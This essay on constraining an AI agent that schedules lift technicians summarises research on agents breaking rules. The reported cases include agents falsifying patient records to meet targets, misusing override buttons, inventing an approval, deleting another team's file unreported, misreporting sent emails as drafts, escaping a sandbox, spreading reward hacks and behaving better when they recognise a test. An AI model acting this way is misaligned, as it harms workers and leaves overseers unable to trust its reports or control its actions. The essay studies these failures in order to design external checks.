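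A model judges quickly and can take all the circumstances into account. Models do very well on questions with a correct legal answer. *Silicon Formalism* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5 to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run with judges. GPT-5 followed the law in every case, while the judges did so 52% of the time.

Whether a measure is proportionate often has no agreed answer until a court has ruled, and models' results on such questions are less reassuring. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared 26 models with 500 people on what counts as reasonable in legal scenarios. The models' answers often fell within the human range, but they favoured the government and corporations more than people's answers did. That bias is a problem in a program that decides how far an employer may go.

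*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) tested models on judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. The models analysed proportionality superficially and gave vague conclusions where the court was firm. They also predicted violations too readily, which would make an agent overcautious. Because the errors run in both directions, a firm cannot correct them by adding a safety margin.

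An agent also has a conflict of interest if it both earns the bonus and judges whether the call is lawful. The firm could have a separate model judge this without any information about the bonus. Besanson is wary of this approach for strict limits, because a second language model is as unpredictable as the agent it is supposed to control.

Referring a question to a person usually gives the most trustworthy answer but takes the most time. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that developers should design agents to obey human laws. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) warns that an agent that had to consult a lawyer on every legal question would be much less efficient. At the lift firm, one question about each of the 11 off-duty technicians every weekday evening would come to 55 a week, which would take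 more than nine hours at ten minutes each.

The three options work better together. The firm can ask a lawyer and the technicians' representative about a type of case once, and turn the answer into a fixed rule for the agent. A model can then look for cases that nobody foresaw when the rule was written, but it can only hold an action until a person has looked at it. If the model is wrong, it may delay a repair or miss a problem, but it cannot loosen the rule.

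According to the workshop report, people also often resent perfect enforcement, even of laws they support. An agent that enforced technicians' rest to the minute would be hard to bear, so the constraints should apply to the agent's own actions. If a technician phones a colleague about a fault at 21:00 on her own initiative, the agent should record the time and move her next start if necessary, but it should not reprimand her.

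### Keeping the letter and defeating the purpose

The precisely worded rule on lorry drivers' breaks once had a gap. According to Müller and Joosten, a driver who alternated one minute of driving with one minute of rest met the letter of the rule but not its purpose, until another regulation closed the gap. An agent that maximises profit under a list of constraints has a reason to look for such gaps.

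An agent that is allowed to offer evening jobs but not assign them can still give worse shifts to technicians who decline. Deleting the records of refusals would not be enough to prevent this, because the payroll still shows who did extra jobs. The program that allocates ordinary shifts should therefore have no access to records of refusals or extra jobs, and should follow a fixed rotation. The firm can also post open jobs on a board that technicians check when they like.

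A fixed response time of 45 minutes does not limit the number of calls. To save daytime hours, the agent could leave routine faults until the evening, and the standby technician could end up with three two-hour calls a night instead of one every other night. If only the calls count as working time, her average week is 43.5 hours, which is under the 48-hour limit. But she would be working for six of her 14 standby hours, so a court would probably count the whole night, which would put the firm over the limit. The firm should allow night calls only for certain reasons, such as trapped people and immediate danger, and alert a manager when the average exceeds one call a night.

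The agent could also shift the pressure to work that nobody measures. Konjen (2025) points out in *Algorithmic Management and the Future of Human Work* that algorithmic evaluation leaves out mentoring and informal leadership because they are hard to measure. Suppose the firm caps repairs at three a day, which take seven and a half of the technician's eight hours, including the drives. If the agent then asks for a 20-minute written report on each repair, she needs an hour and has only half of one. She can finish the reports at home or spend less time teaching the apprentice, and in both cases the agent stays within the cap.

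The remedy is to limit total working time as well as the number of repairs. All the work the agent assigns, plus an allowance for work it does not track, must fit within the shift. Technicians should help set the allowance, because they know what fills their day. Anonymous surveys can then show whether work still continues into the evening.

Each of these remedies closes only a gap that somebody has noticed. The firm can reduce the agent's incentive to find other gaps by giving it no credit for work that technicians do off duty. It can also write the purpose beside each rule, such as "so that technicians can sleep and make plans", and require the agent to refer for review any action that meets the rule but defeats the purpose. The workshop left open whether law-following agents should interpret laws by their text or by their purpose. For an AI manager, it is safer to use a rule's purpose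 only to add restrictions, never to permit something the text forbids.

### Autonomy is a separate goal

A technician can get her full 11 hours of rest every night and still have no say over her working day. Konjen defines autonomy as employees' discretion over which tasks they do and how and when they do them, including being able to depart from an algorithm's recommendations.

Formal permission to depart from an AI system's recommendations may not give workers much freedom. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers, five of whom used systems that directed their work or set its default course. Departing from the system required more explanation than following it. A recruiting director said that "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". Five interviews cannot show how common this is, but they show that workers can feel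 bound by a recommendation even when nobody has ordered them to follow it.

Workers therefore need a set number of refusals for which they don't have to give reasons. The lift firm could let each technician refuse two jobs a week without explanation, plus any job she considers unsafe. The 12 technicians could then refuse up to 24 of the week's 180 jobs for reasons other than safety. A supply chain analyst in the interviews complained that people who ignore the system disrupt everyone else's work, and someone does have to take each refused job. Giving everyone the same allowance and passing refused jobs to colleagues in turn would prevent the jobs from always going to the most obliging person.

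Choice of method means that the agent sets the result and the deadline, such as a lift running safely by 15:00. The technician follows the safety procedures but chooses her route, the order of the steps and when to phone the supplier. If the agent timed each step, she would lose most of that choice.

Using either freedom must not put workers at a hidden disadvantage, which is difficult for them to check. One interviewee, who worked at a multinational chain, wondered why the same colleague always got the bar and whether speed was the reason. An explanation of one day's assignment would not have answered him. Lee and colleagues conclude that workers need to be able to inspect and challenge patterns over time. At the lift firm, each technician could see her own share of night shifts, long drives and dull jobs next to the average, and ask a named manager to explain a gap.

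### A specification for the lift-repair agent

In Besanson's format, every constraint has a source, a class, a test, a place where it is checked and a response. The lift firm's specification could start with the goal of keeping lifts safe and running within the times promised to customers, at the lowest cost, counting overtime and standby at full price. The rules below assume that the technicians have an agreement with the firm.

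| Rule | Source | Class | Where the check sits | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The next shift starts at least 11 hours after work ends | Working Time Directive | Hard | Rota program | Move the start |
| Every seven days include 35 uninterrupted hours of rest | Working Time Directive | Hard | Rota program | Move the start and find cover |
| Work averages at most 48 hours a week, including calls, journeys and extra jobs | Working Time Directive | Hard | Rota program | Stop extra jobs at 46 hours |
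| The agent does not contact off-duty technicians; open jobs go on a board | Staff agreement | Hard | Phone and email systems | Block the message |
| Standby response time is at least 45 minutes | Standby rulings | Hard | Setting the agent cannot change | Refuse the change |
| Night calls are only for trapped people or danger, and average at most one a night | Standby rulings | Referral | Dispatch program | Hold other faults until morning; alert a manager above the average |
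| Van positions are available only for urgent calls and arrival times during shifts | GDPR | Hard | Tracking server | Send nothing |
| The agent keeps no notes on mood, union activity or private messages | GDPR and staff agreement | Hard | Monthly search of its notes | Delete the note and tell a manager |
| A person decides on warnings, dismissals, pay and cuts in hours above 10% | GDPR and staff agreement | Referral | Agent has no tool for these | Let the proposal lapse after five working days |
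| All tasks, plus an allowance for unmeasured work, fit within the shift | Duty to protect health | Hard | Rota program | Remove a job |
| Refusals and extra jobs do not affect ordinary shifts | Staff agreement | Hard | Allocation program does not receive them | Report any pattern to the technicians' representative |
| A new use of data needs approval from a manager and the technicians' representative | Proportionality | Referral | Data access settings | Treat silence after ten working days as a no |
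| Drives are short and dull jobs evenly spread | Firm's preference | Penalty | Agent's score | Subtract points |

Only a manager and the technicians' representative, acting together, should be able to change the table, and each version should carry a date. Before switching the agent on, the firm should test whether any rota satisfies all the rules. Müller and Joosten call this consistency-checking. If the firm counted every standby night as work, the test would show that 12 technicians working full ordinary hours cannot also cover the nights. Without the test, the agent might detect the problem only on a Friday evening, when no lawful option is left.

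The agent may not call off-duty technicians, even in an emergency. Suppose two people are stuck in a lift at 22:30 and the standby technician does not reply within ten minutes. The agent alerts the fire brigade and the manager on duty, but does not call the off-duty technician who lives around the corner. If the manager phones her and she works until midnight, the agent moves the start of her next shift from 08:00 to 11:00.

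## Whether agents keep to their limits under pressure

The lift firm's specification puts most of its checks in programs outside the agent. That takes more work than adding a page of rules to the agent's instructions, and is worthwhile only if agents break written rules often enough to matter. Researchers have tested whether they do by giving agents targets they cannot reach without breaking a rule.

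### Falsifying records to meet a target

*A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on two versions of each of 40 scenarios with a performance target. One version ordered the agent to reach the target, and the other only mentioned how much depended on it. In one scenario, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients a day to a clinical trial, but the database held only 30. Minimax-M2.7 changed the laboratory results of 25 other patients so that they qualified, and recorded this as a data correction.

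Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rules, while Grok 4.20 broke them in 62.8% of runs. Nine of the 12 models broke rules in at least a quarter of their runs. Ignorance does not explain most of this, because when the researchers asked the models to grade their own runs, seven of the 11 that had broken rules judged at least 82% of those runs unethical. Models manipulated data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal article, but in 4.5% when preparing a grant application with almost the same task.

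Only four of the 40 scenarios concern corporate, personnel or legal work, and the agents worked alone on computer files for at most 50 steps. They had no staff to deal with again the next day. Falsified records are still a realistic danger for an AI manager. If the lift firm's agent could edit the record of hours, it could make a tired technician look rested, and the rota program would then approve an illegal shift. The agent should be able to read that record but not change it.

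Newer models were not always safer. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 broke rules in 6.3% of runs, and its successor, GPT-5.5, did so in 21.2%, so an employer needs to repeat its tests whenever the vendor replaces the model.

### Rules in a handbook

An AI manager often finds its rules in documents, as Luna did in the staff handbook. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models, whose weights anyone can download, in seven invented organisations with staff directories, internal documents, chat and work tools. The researchers gave the models ordinary jobs that no agent could finish without breaking a rule. In one version the person who assigned the job stated the rule, and in another the same rule appeared only in a document that the job pointed to. The researchers ran each job with and without pressure to finish. The pressure was an instruction to see the job through and up to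 six automatic reminders.

| Where the rule was | Runs that broke it without pressure | Runs that broke it under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| In the person's instruction | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| In an internal document | 32.2% | 43.6% |

In 87 of 98 sampled breaches of document rules under pressure, the agent had first written the rule in its own reasoning. The agents usually justified the breach by citing the user's goal.

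This test comes closest to managing people. The agent works inside an organisation with nobody approving each step, and some of the rules protect people who have asked not to hear from it. But those people were outside contacts, not employees, and they never answered. Stopping was also the only permitted outcome, whereas the lift agent can often hire a contractor or wait until morning. Results varied widely by model. Under pressure, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of document rules and gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%.

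### How the newest models compare

The strongest commercial models do better. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security start-up in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

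In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in file storage shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it. An AI manager can harm people in the same way, by solving its assigned problem at the expense of someone outside the conversation. However, most of the scenarios have little to do with staff management, and each ran only a few times. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%.

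Even a low rate adds up for an agent that runs around the clock. Suppose the lift agent faces pressure to break a rest rule once every weekday evening, or 260 times a year. At 0.8% it would break the rule about twice a year, at 4.1% about 11 times, and at 62.8% about 163 times. These rates come from different tasks, so the real ones could be higher or lower.

Stricter instructions reduce cheating but don't eliminate it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking challenges under three sets of instructions. Models cheated in 33.0% of runs without a warning, and in 8.5% when given a list of forbidden methods and a threat of automatic failure. Four models cheated more after a warning, and cheating shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's own computers. Hacking challenges have little in common with staff scheduling, but this change in method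 is relevant to any employer that bans one method at a time.

### Forgetting a rule

Luna broke its attendance policy because it lost track of the policy, not to gain anything. 凤凰网 also blames a lack of initiative and uneven enforcement of rules.

A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once. When a long-running agent reaches the limit, its software usually condenses the earlier text into a summary. The software in Unfinished-Bench kept the first message, which contained the job, and had the model summarise the rest. An agent built this way always keeps its goal but loses any handbook rule that the summary leaves out.

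Forgetting a rule has no motive, so neither a larger penalty nor removing the bonus for a late repair prevents it. Forgetting can also seem to help workers at first and hurt them later. The employee at Andon Market eventually lost the job under the rule that Luna had forgotten. A short test is unlikely to reveal this failure, because an agent that remembers a rule for an hour may still forget it over a season.

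At Andon Market, a simple program outside the model that counted late arrivals would have been enough to alert a person the third time the employee was late, which called for a formal warning. The employee was late so often that this probably happened within the first week or two, while there was still time to improve.

### What a gate outside the model can stop

A phone system that blocks calls to resting technicians enforces the rest rule regardless of what the model does, while a rest rule in the agent's instructions works only if the model keeps track of it and follows it.

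The gate also holds if someone persuades the agent to break a limit. Claudius was the agent in an earlier shop that Andon Labs helped to run. According to The Next Web, Anthropic staff persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes at a loss. A technician who needs money might persuade the lift agent to let her skip her rest.

A gate with an emergency override is much weaker. Many of the tools in Unfinished-Bench refused the forbidden step but offered an override. Using it was the most common way to break a rule, in 52 of 178 runs the researchers examined. In one example, a research grant needed two signatures and had only one. The model Gemma 4 12B noted that the override was meant for payments a bank had returned, then used it anyway. Another model, Muse Glimmer 30B, invented a finance director's approval and submitted a regulatory return. At the lift firm, only the manager on duty should have the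 override, with a login that the agent cannot use.

A gate on calls and rotas leaves other failures open:

| What goes wrong | Does the gate stop it? | What else the firm needs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent calls a resting technician to earn a bonus | Yes | Nothing more |
| The agent forgets the rest rule | Yes | Nothing more |
| The record wrongly lists her as on duty | No | A way for technicians to correct the record |
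| The agent asks a colleague on shift to phone her | No | A check of messages that mention absent staff |
| The agent never answers her request for a night off | No | A timer that approves the request |
| The agent presses her during her shift to give up a free evening | No | A person she can complain to |
| The agent gives the manager a misleading case for dismissal | No | A hearing before the manager reads it |

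An unanswered request is one of many failures that a gate cannot prevent, because a gate blocks forbidden actions but cannot make an agent do what it should. The Next Web reported that when two doctors tried to buy mugs at Andon Market in June, the agent Luna was offline, and the employee in the shop could not take their money because nobody had authorised it. For every duty the agent must perform, such as approving leave or answering a safety call, the firm needs a deadline and a person who takes over if the agent misses it.

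Capable agents may also attack the gate. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from an environment that was meant to be offline and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A rota agent has less reason to do this and usually uses fewer skills, but the firm should still keep the gate's passwords and settings on a system that the agent cannot reach.

Agents that share notes can learn to cheat from one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When agents started with an empty shared record, 33% cheated. When they saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, and 34% still did when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat. These agents were passing automatic checks on tasks, not managing staff. Even so, a firm that uses one agent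 by day and another by night should send reports of blocked calls to a manager and keep them out of the agents' shared notes.

### How people work under software that manages them

Limits on an agent also need to fit how people respond to it, and the evidence on their responses varies greatly with what the software does. Bing Bai, Hengchen Dai and colleagues (2022) ran a 15-day field experiment in an Alibaba warehouse. A machine gave half of the workers their lists of items to pick, and a person gave the other half theirs, although the same rule decided both. Workers thought the machine's assignments were fairer, and those who received them picked about 16% to 18% more efficiently.

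In an online experiment with 228 people, Min Kyung Lee (2018) found that participants considered algorithms as fair as human managers for assigning work and setting schedules, but less fair for hiring and evaluating performance. The participants read about invented workers, so they had nothing at stake.

Siliang Tong and colleagues (2021) measured employees' output at a financial technology company and found that those who received feedback generated by AI performed 12.9% better than those who received it from human managers. But telling employees that their feedback came from AI lowered performance by 5.4%. European employers cannot avoid that loss by hiding the AI's role, because workers have a right to know how their employer uses their data.

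Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek (2024) ran four experiments with nearly 1,200 people and found stronger resistance to monitoring by AI than by a person. Participants who believed that AI was watching them felt less autonomous than those watched by a person. In one experiment they also came up with fewer ideas, and over 30% criticised the monitoring, compared with about 7% of those monitored by a person. Arthur Jago and colleagues (2024) found that people also see workers as lower in status when an algorithm manages them.

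None of this settles how technicians would react to an agent that runs their whole working day. Output and opinion rose together in the warehouse, but a worker who needs the wage may also pick faster under a manager she dislikes. What people say about a future AI manager is even weaker evidence. *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports six workshops in which 13 managers and 10 workers imagined AI copies of managers. The participants worried about accountability, trust and being replaceable. These concerns are useful to a designer but do not predict who would resign or work more slowly.

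The choice of tasks also limits the evidence. In *AI and jobs*, del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) calculated that more than 70% of experiments on generative AI and work used simple, well-defined tasks. Picking items from a list is that kind of task, unlike diagnosing a broken lift. An employer should therefore measure its own results, including how many people leave, instead of relying on the warehouse figures.

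### Three checks on a working agent

**Contacts during rest.** The simplest check compares the times of outgoing calls and messages with the hours each technician worked, two records the lift firm already needs. A short program can list every contact made in the 11 hours after a technician stopped work, and none should come from the agent.

The times must come from the phone and email systems, not from the agent. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that Britain's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and that most would not admit it when asked. In Unfinished-Bench, gpt-oss-120b sent an unapproved notice to 6,412 email subscribers and then reported that the notice was still a draft.

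The check should also cover blocked attempts. If an agent tries to call resting technicians 30 times a month and the gate blocks every call, the agent has broken no rule, but it would break one on the first evening the gate failed.

An employer or inspector can connect a copy of the agent to simulated technicians and give it a reason to interrupt someone's rest. For example, a customer offers a bonus while one technician is resting and the standby technician does not answer. The tester repeats this with the rule against contacting resting staff in the agent's instructions and then in the handbook, with and without pressure to finish the job. To test whether the agent forgets a rule, the tester can state it in the first simulated week and give the agent a reason to break it in the eighth.

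A few runs without a breach are weak evidence that an agent keeps to its limits. If an agent breaks a rule with probability p, the chance of seeing no breach in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Seeing none therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only breach rates above roughly 3 ÷ n. After 60 runs without a breach, the true rate could still be 5%, and it takes about 300 to rule out rates above 1%.

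The agent may also behave better because it recognises a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when one added line mentioned that the environment was a benchmark. The same line barely changed the older Fable 5.1's rate, from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work very tentative, and it covers one artificial task. Testers should still give the simulated technicians ordinary names, believable work histories and messy replies, and compare the results with the real call records.

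A technician can see her own rota but can't tell from it whether turning down extra jobs made it worse. An auditor can rank all 12 technicians by how many unpopular shifts they received over three months and see where those who refused extra jobs most often fall.

Suppose six technicians usually refuse and six usually accept. There are 924 ways to choose six people out of 12, so if refusals made no difference, the six who refuse would fill all six of the worst places in about 0.1% of cases. They would fill at least five of those places in 37 of the 924 cases, or 4%. Either result is a good reason to investigate, but neither proves retaliation. Technicians with small children may refuse evening jobs and also ask for unpopular early shifts. The auditor can separate the two explanations by running the allocation program again with the refusals swapped. If the rota changes, the program has access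 to information it should not have.

### Does an audit mean more surveillance?

Each of these checks needs records, which workers have reason to distrust. A log of contacts shows who answered at 22:00, and a vindictive manager could use a list of refusals to retaliate. An employer could also cite the need to audit its agent as an excuse for keeping everything.

The objection is stronger against some records than others. Simulated staff produce no data about real people. The contact check can record the time, channel and recipient of the agent's message, and whether the gate blocked it, without recording the text or when the worker opened it. The worker's hours are already on file because the law requires it.

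Comparing shifts is harder because it requires the names of those who refused. Replacing the names with codes does little to hide identities in a team of 12, where everybody knows who never works Thursdays. To keep the refusals from both the manager and the agent, the technicians' representative could hold the list, run the comparison every three months and tell the manager only whether the rota needs investigating.

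Deleting the list afterwards protects technicians from its later misuse, but destroys evidence they may need in court. The firm can give each technician a copy of her own refusals and rota before it deletes the rest, so she can decide what to keep.
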